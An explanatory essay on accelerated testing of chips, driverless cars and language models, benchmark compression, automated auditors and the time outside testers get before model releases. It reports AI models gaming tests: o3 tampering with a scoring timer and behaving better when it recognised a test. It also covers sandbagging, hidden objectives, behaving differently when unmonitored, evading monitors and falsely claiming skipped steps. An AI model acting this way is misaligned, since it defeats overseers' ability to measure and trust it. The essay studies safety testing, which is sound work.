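A manufacturer can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip will last that long. Testing more chips doesn't help much if hardly any of them fail. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, the precision of a failure-rate estimate depends on the number of failures. A test in which five out of ten units fail is therefore more informative than one in which two out of a thousand fail. So engineers raise the temperature, voltage or humidity to make units fail sooner.

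The Arrhenius model describes how heat speeds up failures that come from chemical reactions or from atoms migrating through a material:

acceleration factor = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tu − 1/Ts)]

Tu is the temperature in use and Ts the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy, Ea, measures how strongly the failure process responds to heat, and 0.7 eV is a common value for electronics. For a chip that runs at 55°C in use and 125°C in the test:

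- Ea/k is 0.7 ÷ 0.00008617, or about 8,120.
- 1/Tu − 1/Ts is 1/328 − 1/398, or about 0.000536.
- Their product is about 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78.

Ten years of use therefore take about 47 days in the oven. But the factor depends heavily on the activation energy, which NIST puts at anywhere from about 0.3 eV to 1.5 eV or more, depending on the materials and the type of failure. The same 47 days represent very different amounts of use for different failures:

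| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 47 days in the oven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 10 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.9 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 10 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 65 years |

If one type of failure in a chip has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and another has 0.3 eV, a test that finds no failures is evidence about ten years of normal use for the first type but only ten months for the second. Engineers therefore have to analyse each type of failure separately.

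Speeding up a test with heat works only if the heat accelerates the same failure that would eventually occur in normal use. According to a guide from the standards organisation ASTM, this assumption is crucial to the validity of the final estimate. It can be wrong for ordinary materials. Heating an adhesive, for example, can start chemical reactions that would never happen at room temperature, so a glue that would have held for decades may fail the test.

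Engineers can partly check the assumption that heat only makes failures happen sooner by testing at several temperatures. If it holds, the failure times at each temperature should follow the same pattern, scaled by a constant factor. A change in the pattern suggests that a different kind of failure has become dominant.

### What could play the part of heat?

The nearest equivalent of an oven test for a language model is a test that puts it under unusual pressure, such as tight deadlines, conflicting instructions, repeated chances to cheat or prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 8% of tasks under severe pressure, 2% under moderate pressure and 0.5% under mild pressure. The rate falls by a factor of four at each step. If ordinary use is two steps below mild pressure, the rate there should be about 0.03%. Testers would need about 10,000 trials without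 a failure to establish a bound that low directly, so extrapolating would save a lot of work.

However, there is no established equivalent of the Arrhenius equation for this extrapolation. The rate may not keep falling by a factor of four, and the levels of pressure have no natural unit. Testers could check the extrapolation by measuring the rate in ordinary use, but that requires the trials they hoped to avoid. They might measure it once and reuse the result for later models, but this assumes that a new model responds to pressure as the old one did.

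Pressure may also cause a different failure. A model that gives in to a bullying user doesn't necessarily have the same fault as one that quietly pursues its own aims when nobody is pushing it. Fixing the first fault might not reduce the second.

Another problem is that a language model, unlike a chip being tested in an oven, may recognise an extreme scenario as a test and behave better because of it, as o3 did. More pressure could therefore make a failure rarer, and extrapolating from the test would underestimate how often it happens in normal use.

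Hardware engineers can shorten a test more gently by removing idle time. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference*, a software vendor's manual, gives the example of a washing machine that runs for six hours a week. Running it continuously makes the test 28 times shorter without any abnormal stress. The equivalent for an AI agent is to skip the hours it spends waiting for replies. This doesn't shorten the test for systems that already run without a break, such as a computer server or a constantly busy agent.

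High-pressure tests are still a good way to find faults, but they are less suited to demonstrating reliability. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* makes a similar distinction for hardware. Engineers widely accept that forcing a few units to fail and fixing the causes is useful. Using the same kind of test to demonstrate reliability is more doubtful, because it assumes that engineers have identified the dominant failure and that stress speeds it up. Both assumptions are currently hard to defend for a language model. A team can learn a lot from the failures it provokes, but it can't use a week of these tests to claim a specific number of years of safe use.

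### Skipping the uneventful miles

Driverless cars are an example of how much testers can speed up their work when they know more about the dangers. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

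At the same average speed, driving 275 million miles would take about 1,260 years. Gigaflow's simulator could generate that much driving in 30 hours, but it doesn't produce the camera images needed to test the car's full software.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues instead reduced the number of miles needed. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so most simulated miles provide little information about crashes. They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these mattered most. The training left out the uneventful moments and joined the dangerous ones together, so that uneventful data didn't swamp the algorithm. They reported that the resulting tests were between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones. They also tested a real car on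 a track, where it responded to simulated traffic.

A car will crash far more often in such traffic than on a real road, so testers have to convert the result back to real frequencies. They do this by giving each crash a weight:

weight = probability of the events in real traffic ÷ probability of the same events in the test

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of trials. Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply in one in 10,000 real encounters, but in half of the simulated ones. Each crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 50 crashes, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, which is one crash per 100,000 real encounters. With ordinary traffic, testers would need about five million encounters to see 50 crashes. The figures are invented, but they show how testing can become several thousand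 times faster.

Making cut-ins more frequent in a test is much easier to justify than heating a chip in an oven, because the manoeuvre is the same as on the road and only its frequency changes. But testers must know the real frequency to estimate the crash rate. If they assume that drivers cut in once in 10,000 encounters and the real figure is once in 5,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

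These methods also need a simulation that contains every important danger. If the car brakes hard whenever it sees a certain kind of advertising on a lorry, and no simulated lorry carries that advertising, the estimated risk will leave out this behaviour, however many trials are run.

The same method could work for some faults in language models. Suppose one real task in 200 has a loophole in its scoring rule, and a model cheats in 5% of those tasks. Testers could measure the 5% rate by studying only tasks with loopholes, then conclude that the model cheats in about 0.025% of all tasks. Developers can estimate how common some loopholes are from records of how people use their models, but they can't do so for loopholes that nobody has noticed, like the fault in *Q\*bert* that people missed for decades.

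### Running part of a benchmark

Benchmark compression is running part of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and estimating a model's full score from the result. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the method in *Are We Testing Too Much?*. They cite studies of several widely used benchmarks in which fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set.

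Testers can ask a model only some of a test's questions because many questions measure much the same ability. The simplest method is to choose questions at random. A more elaborate method uses a record of how earlier models answered every question. If the same models tend to get questions 12, 57 and 203 right, testers can ask a new model only one of the three and give its answer three times the weight.

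The saving from testing on a subset of a benchmark depends on new models having the same pattern of strengths as old ones. Ling and colleagues report that the advantage of selected subsets over random ones can shrink when models improve substantially, and conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark. A subset can also preserve the overall ranking of models while reversing the order of two that are close together.

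Adaptive tests choose each question based on the model's previous answers. A model that gets a hard question right receives a harder one next, as in some computerised exams for people. This reduces the number of questions but can make the test take longer. If each task takes ten minutes, a company with enough computers can run a full benchmark of 1,000 tasks at once and have the results in ten minutes. An adaptive test that needs only 50 tasks must run them one after another, which takes more than eight hours.

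Other methods stop the test as soon as the result is clear. They skip many questions when one model is obviously better, but may need almost the whole benchmark to separate two similar ones. Testers need a statistical rule that allows for repeated checking, because if they look at the results after every question and stop when they like what they see, they can mistake a lucky streak for a real difference.

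Benchmark compression is riskier for finding rare failures than for estimating average scores. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 10 out of 5,000 questions. If testers choose 1,000 questions at random, they have about an 11% chance of missing all ten. If they choose 100, the chance is about 82%. The average score would hardly change, since it is 99.8% on the full set and 100% on a sample that misses every failure. Testers who care about those ten answers would want to run all 5,000 questions, or find out which kinds of question cause the failures and add more of them.

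### Predicting scores nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried to skip whole benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers had reported only 23.3% of the possible scores, so the researchers built a program called BenchPress to fill in the rest.

BenchPress first rescales the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. It then predicts each missing score as follows:

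predicted score = overall average + adjustment for the model + adjustment for the benchmark + correction

To calculate the correction, the program learns two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark from the known scores. It multiplies the model's first number by the benchmark's first, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that using more than two pairs made the predictions worse. When they analyzed the completed table, the main pattern was general ability, and the second pattern separated models by the kinds of task they were relatively good at.

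BenchPress was also tested on 27 models as if each had just come out. For each one, it learned only from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The newest model was GPT-5.1.

| Scores known for the new model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

These errors look smaller than they should because the calculation counts each score that BenchPress was given as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and BenchPress was given ten of them, ten of the 25 errors are zero by definition, and the median of all 25 is the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The predictions do improve as BenchPress is given more scores, but part of the drop from 9.20 to 2.57 comes from the added zeros.

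Estimates with a typical error of about five points are accurate enough to decide which of several design choices deserves a full test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly to compare checkpoints, and that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Cheaper estimates would let developers examine more checkpoints, which would help them detect behaviours that appear and disappear during training.

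The predictions are much less suitable for deciding that a model is safe, because BenchPress can only combine patterns from earlier models. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, for example, good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to work as an agent. If the two had gone together in every earlier model, a program like BenchPress would predict a good agent score from the chat results, and its error would be largest for the kind of unsafe model that the tests are meant to catch.

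A new kind of failure is even harder to predict, because the table may have no benchmark for it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress is unreliable for a model that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one, and that running a benchmark can show where a model fails as well as how often. Their analysis also gives some reason to doubt that safety follows from general ability, since a benchmark listed only as "Safety" was among the five with the weakest link to the main pattern in the scores.

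The predictions could still help safety testers who run the real tests. A measured score far from the predicted one suggests that something about the new model is unusual, even if the score itself looks acceptable. Testers with only a day could use these differences to decide what to investigate first.

### When models do the testing

Compression reduces the number of tests, but someone still has to invent them and judge the results. An automated auditor gives both jobs to language models. A typical audit goes like this:

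- A developer writes a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model will help a manager hide fraud.
- The auditor, a language model, invents a company and plays everyone in it. It writes the manager's emails and makes up the contents of any file that the tested model opens.
- The auditor adapts to what the tested model does. It may also go back a few steps and try another approach.
- A second language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

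Developers can run hundreds of these conversations at once, so an audit could fit into Anthropic's 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the auditor writes the correspondents' replies, it can also shorten tasks that would otherwise involve long waits.

A fair way to measure an auditor is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic did this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), using an agent that investigates a model with a range of tools. The model had a hidden objective that three out of four human teams had found in an earlier exercise. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations run in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%, but the combined system still missed the objective more often than it found it. Auditors have probably improved since 2025, although the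 models they audit have too.

The judge adds its own errors, and the rates it produces depend heavily on the scoring scale, as the tests of OLMo 3 showed. A comparison between two models is more reliable than either model's absolute rate, provided the judge, instructions and scale stay the same.

False alarms become a serious problem when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 out of 10,000 transcripts, and the judge catches 80% of bad transcripts but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 8 bad transcripts and 200 harmless ones. People can read those 208 transcripts instead of all 10,000, so the judge still saves them a lot of work. But if nobody reads them and the developers treat the number of flags as a measure of how often the model misbehaves, their estimate will be about 20 times too high.

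Some of the methods that Ling and colleagues review correct for this by having people label a small sample. From the sample, testers estimate how often the judge is right and adjust the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But if the testers believe the judge's false-alarm rate is 2% when it is really 2.1%, they will estimate 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely takes tens of thousands of labelled transcripts. For rare faults, it is better to have people read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't.

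Automated auditors are probably weakest on long tasks. The auditor has to keep an invented world consistent, and every contradiction is a clue that the world isn't real. If it makes a noticeable slip in 0.5% of steps, a 20-step conversation has about a 10% chance of containing one, but a 200-step task has a 63% chance. Judging also gets harder, because the evidence may consist of several actions that each look harmless and are hundreds of steps apart.

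Testers can reduce the first problem by giving the model real software and files, so that the auditor only has to invent the people. They can address the second by planting faults that unfold over many steps and measuring how many the judge catches. A good catch rate on short chats does not show that the judge will catch these longer faults. The auditor and judge may also share a blind spot with the tested model, especially if the same company trained all three on similar data.

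### Can people keep up with the output?

All these methods leave some material for people to check, and a study of software development suggests what happens when that material grows quickly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

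The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Compared with early 2025, the total number was 3.1 times higher, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The way the company checked code changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
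| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work mostly by approving more pull requests without comment.

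This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues are cautious about these results because the company may have used AI for safer changes, and because such measures miss security holes, code that will be hard to maintain and unnoticed faults.

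The study shows that human review did not grow with output, even though output only tripled over more than a year and the company was free to appoint more reviewers. It doesn't follow that the human reviews were unnecessary. Nobody planted faults to see how many the people or the AI reviewers would catch, so the study can't show which was better.

Reviewing code also differs from testing a model for safety, because every pull request is a separate change and a fault in one that nobody read can go straight into the product. A model's episodes can all come from the same weights, so a random sample is evidence about the rest even if it covers only a small share of them. The falling percentages in the table would therefore be less worrying for a safety team that chose its sample at random.

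Missed faults would be more worrying if the model were trying to avoid detection. A bug in customer-support software usually annoys somebody, who reports it. Sabotage by a capable model might prompt no complaints or repairs, so a steady rate of reverted changes would offer little reassurance. A safety team would learn more by secretly adding known examples of sabotage to the material under review and counting how many the reviewers catch, both on a quiet day and when the queue has tripled.

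## Records of how long testers get

Companies state some evaluation windows in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Others are known only from news reports, which mostly relied on anonymous sources.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test new models. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's account of the same report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

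Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A test lasting a few days would have ended long before then.

Testers might not need two months to make the same discovery today. The original testers were new to GPT-4 and probably had to invent many of their tests along the way. Once testers have a good test for a dangerous capability, they can run it on the next model on the first day. OpenAI made a similar point in its reply to the report, saying that automating some tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

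Whether automation makes up for the lost time depends on how much it speeds up the search. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a particular capability on any day of testing, and need 60 days on average. Then:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−window ÷ average search time)

The table compares this with a search that automation has made ten times faster.

| Window | Average search of 60 days | Average search of 6 days |
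|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11% | 69% |
| 15 days | 22% | 92% |
| 4 weeks | 37% | 99% |
| 6 months | 95% | almost 100% |

With a tenfold speed-up, one week of testing accomplishes more than four weeks did before. OpenAI's reply could therefore be right for capabilities that its automated tests measure well. But if GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find because nobody had thought to look for them, automation would do much less to help testers find the next unexpected one, and the middle column would be the better guide.

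The Financial Times report raised two problems besides the length of the testing window. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning models on specialised data, for example to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the report, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that nobody had set a standard for such work, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Its system card for o3, published a few days later, mentions special training to produce a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Testing that version shows what the model will reveal when it doesn't refuse, but training a model not to refuse isn't the same as training it on more biology.

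The other complaint, from a former technical employee, was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Their capabilities may well have been, but a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from apparently aligned to clearly misaligned in about 30 updates. A developer can address this with little extra work by repeating the automated tests on the version it releases.

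No later account adds a named witness to the claim that testers got only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats that some testers had less than a week, and reports OpenAI's defence that it used automated tools and "near final" models. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that when Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Eight sources are enough to take the claim seriously, but their accounts don't show how long each tester had with each model.

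### METR's time with o3

The o3 system card gives a firmer figure for one of the model's outside testers, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. According to the card, METR's work "spanned 15 days" and covered earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results to help METR interpret its findings.

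The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that the same evaluation lasted three weeks. One figure may count the days METR worked and the other the days it had access. Both are longer than the window of less than a week that the Financial Times sources described, but other testers may have started later than METR.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the surrounding programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that o3 would score higher if testers put more effort into bringing out its abilities.

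The scaffold matters because a model may fail a task it is able to do if the scaffold causes the failure, for example by cutting off a file the model needs to read. Testers have to read the failed runs, fix the scaffold and try again, and each round takes time. METR had about ten days to test o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and couldn't confidently put an upper limit on its abilities, because many failures still looked fixable and small improvements to the scaffold had raised performance substantially.

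Despite the short window, METR found a serious fault in o3. The model tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. In one task, which asked it to make code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer so it recorded an implausibly short time.

Testers can find a fault this common quickly. If o3 cheats on that task about 21% of the time, the chance of seeing no cheating in 24 runs is only 0.4%. Even if it cheated 1% of the time, a few hundred runs would very probably reveal it. More days would help testers find rarer faults, or faults in tasks that METR hadn't had time to build.

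They wouldn't necessarily help with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, it might not have been detectable there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. The summary also says that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances and that tests during development may also be important, which is close to the argument for assessing the whole training run.

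### What a few more weeks would allow

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the lengths of time that outside testers get with models and describes what they can do in each. It reports that testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

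With one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues argue, testers can often find only the obvious problems. They can run public benchmarks, reuse existing prompts and try standard ways of getting around a model's refusals. In three weeks or less, they usually can't:

- design new tests, or adapt old ones to the new model
- build a scaffold specially for the model
- rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

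With a longer window, testers can do all of this and also repeat tests often enough to get reliable statistics. They should then miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and also raise fewer false alarms because they have time to check whether a surprising result was an accident.

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. They therefore don't separate the benefit of extra days from the benefit of extra labour. Ten people working for one week put in as many hours as two people working for five weeks, and the larger team may be just as good for reading transcripts. But if testers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, adding people won't save much time.

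Longer windows also require the developer to assign staff to support and oversee the outside testers, and may force it to delay the release. The model may also change during a long test, so that the findings describe a version nobody will use. Accelerated training makes this problem worse, because the developer can make more changes in the same four weeks. The developer could freeze the model for the whole period, which would slow its work, or let testers do the slow work on an earlier checkpoint and repeat the main tests on the final version. OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3.

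These are the windows with a figure attached:

| Model | Tester | Window and version | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety testers | Six months | Financial Times sources |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Access one week before release, to an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 | METR | 15 days, with earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| o3 | Other testers | Days | Financial Times sources |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside testers | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
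| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |

The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR's list of publications. The table supports the claim that outside testers often had about a week or two in 2025. It is weaker evidence of a steady decline since GPT-4, because GPT-4's six months probably included OpenAI's own work, while the later figures are for particular outside groups. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 isn't directly comparable, because it took place before internal use rather than before release.

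More recently, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. It doesn't name the testers or the models, so the table can't include these cases. The article also describes a limit on requests, which a count of days doesn't capture. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its request cap before they can run a large test.

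The cap on test runs can matter more than the length of the testing period. Suppose the connection handles 100 test runs an hour and five groups share it equally. Each group gets 20 runs an hour, or 3,360 in a week of continuous testing. By the rule of three, a week without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,100. Four weeks would lower that limit to one in 4,500, but a single week with a cap ten times higher would lower it to one in 11,000. A developer that can't delay a release could therefore still give testers much stronger evidence about rare failures by giving them more computing power, though they would have no more time to think of new tests.

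Deeper access can also save time, for example when developers let testers see the probability that a language model gives to each possible next token. If a harmful answer begins with a token that has a probability of one in 10,000, testers can see that probability after one request, whereas they would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the token itself. This works best for short answers, because in a long task the model can reach the same harmful result by too many routes for testers to add up the probabilities.

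### Compute, calendar or event

The length of a testing window matters less if testing starts at the wrong time. Developers have timed tests by the amount of computing power used in training, by the date, and by events such as a release.

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner, even during training. Effective compute is the raw amount of computing adjusted for better methods. For example, if a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, using it counts as doubling effective compute.

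A fourfold rise leaves room for a lot of training. Suppose Anthropic tests a model after it has used an amount of compute *C*. The next test is due at 4*C*, and by then the model has used another 3*C*:

share of compute between the tests = 3*C* ÷ 4*C* = 75%

More generally, if tests take place at every *k*-fold rise, up to 1 − 1/*k* of a run can fall between tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) set tests at every doubling, which leaves up to 50% of a run between them. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold rise, which leaves up to 83%. All three companies have since revised these policies.

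A fourfold interval could also leave the final model untested. If training stops when total compute is 3.9 times what it was at the last test, the compute rule doesn't require another test, even though 74% of that compute was used after the last one. The developer then needs a separate rule that requires a test before anyone uses the model.

The three-month limit was meant to prevent long gaps between tests, but it works only for slow runs. For example, a run might use compute at a steady rate and have its first test a quarter of the way through. If the run takes a year, the limit requires further tests after six and nine months, so no more than a quarter of the compute is used between tests. If it takes 100 days, the first test is on day 25 and the compute rule requires the next on day 100. The three-month limit wouldn't require one until about day 116, after the run has ended, so 75% of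 the compute is used between the two tests. Speeding up training therefore removes the limit's protection even if the policy stays the same.

The compute rule at least keeps pace with a faster run, which is why the continuity argument of Shah and colleagues supports it. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the Kimi K2.6 experiment, 20 steps of reinforcement learning greatly widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour. Such a short run would add very little to the compute used to pre-train a large model. A developer that wants to catch changes like this needs to test after each stage of training, however little compute the stage used.

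*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes event-based rules that its members use to decide which models need a thorough test. They look for signs that a training run may produce a large jump in capability, such as a new architecture, a much better algorithm or plans for a major product launch. Some developers also track a few benchmarks that take little compute throughout training, and a score well above the usual trend prompts a closer look. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt one, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

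The right event to test before also depends on the danger. People with few resources usually can't misuse a model until a company releases it, so the forum considers it reasonable to test for this kind of misuse close to the release. But a model that deceives its testers or takes unexpected actions on its own can do damage inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, goes further in a post quoted by Axios, arguing that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". On his view, a test in the week before release comes too late, even if the testers have plenty of time.

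An event-based rule works only if somebody notices the event. A benchmark of scientific knowledge will rise when a model learns more science, but it may not change when the model becomes more focused on satisfying its grader, as o3 did. Cheap benchmarks are therefore a sensible way to decide when to run extra tests, but they don't justify skipping the scheduled ones.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the clearest rule on how long testers get. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers that sign it must give outside testers at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, or four weeks, compared with the one week testers had with Claude Sonnet 4. The code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

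The code allows three standards of appropriate access, which it calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest what each could involve, though a developer could read the code differently. For a minor update, testers might only need to send prompts and read the answers. If a model is much more capable than its predecessors, they could also fine-tune it and see some of its internal activity. If a model's release depends on the test results, they would get the most demanding level, which is full access to its internal workings.

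The Frontier Model Forum describes how long tests usually take but sets no minimum. Developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Checking whether the model has a specific skill that would remove an obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. Realistic simulations of an entire threat, in which novices might attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, take so many resources that the forum doesn't expect developers to run them for every model.

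These times are shorter than the EU's four weeks, but they come from developers testing their own models. An in-house team can start preparing months ahead, already has working tools and can ask the people who trained the model. An outside group may spend its first days getting its scaffold to work, so it needs more time to do the same job.

The company policies mostly concern when to test and what to do about the results. OpenAI's o3 system card, the first under its updated Preparedness Framework, describes automated tests throughout training and a final set on the versions OpenAI was considering for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains what outside testers can receive, which may include early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning, but it doesn't promise them a minimum number of days. OpenAI does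 mention one review that took several weeks. Outside experts checked its methods for estimating how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become after malicious fine-tuning. They reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own because few outside groups had the resources to repeat them.

Pre-release testing by outsiders remains largely voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies choose whether to provide access, testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows and limited connections to this dependence. A tester who refuses a five-day window may get no access at all, so accepting a short window doesn't show that the tester considers it adequate.

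### What a number of days leaves out

Testers may have access to a model for much longer than they spend testing it. METR spent roughly one workday bringing out the abilities of each model in its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models. These models were openly available, so METR's access had no deadline. Its staff time was limited, however, and it says that a better scaffold might have made the models much more capable. A rule guaranteeing testers 20 business days of access would not have given METR more staff time.

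Money can also limit testing, and more time with the model doesn't reduce the expense. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing began.

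Some outside testing is not tied to a release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public evidence about how well each company controls its AI agents. An assessment like this can inform the testing of several later models. Counting only the days between when testers receive a model and when it is released would miss this work and make the testers look less prepared than they were.

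The company also partly controls what the public learns about a test. OpenAI has testers sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish to protect its secrets and correct factual errors. It pays them unless they decline, but says payment never depends on the results. These terms are understandable for work on an unreleased product, but they mean that the absence of complaints about a published testing window isn't strong evidence that the testers were satisfied.

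A short window doesn't mean that testers missed something. METR caught o3 cheating in about two weeks, and a well-prepared team with automated tests could learn more in five days than an unprepared one in a month. More time also doesn't make up for using the wrong tests. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and that evaluations designed for models doing shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions by models that work alone for long periods. If every test lasts an hour, testers could use all 20 business days and still miss a failure that takes a week to develop.

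## Case reports from 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of serious failures that their tests had missed. All of the failures began inside the companies, with models the public couldn't yet use or in tests with the usual safeguards turned off.

### A day with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as the model's test results during training looked good enough. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a step. Before the model could work as an agent in internal tools, where it can run commands and edit files, a team would spend 24 hours checking whether it might act against the company. This is a form of staged internal deployment, in which a company first gives a model to a few employees and then widens access as evidence builds up.

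During those 24 hours, a small group tested the model while specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. According to Anthropic, they:

- ran a large automated audit, then a version of it that suppressed the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness
- checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose in tests of dangerous skills
- measured how well it could evade safeguards, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
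- gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important security keys.

Replaying a week of requests in a day is a good use of acceleration, but staff had written those requests for older models. Anthropic later attributed much of the risk to the new kinds of work that people give a more capable model, and old requests contain little of that work.

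The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. It was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had skipped. The team recommended wider internal use, which began on February 24 after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

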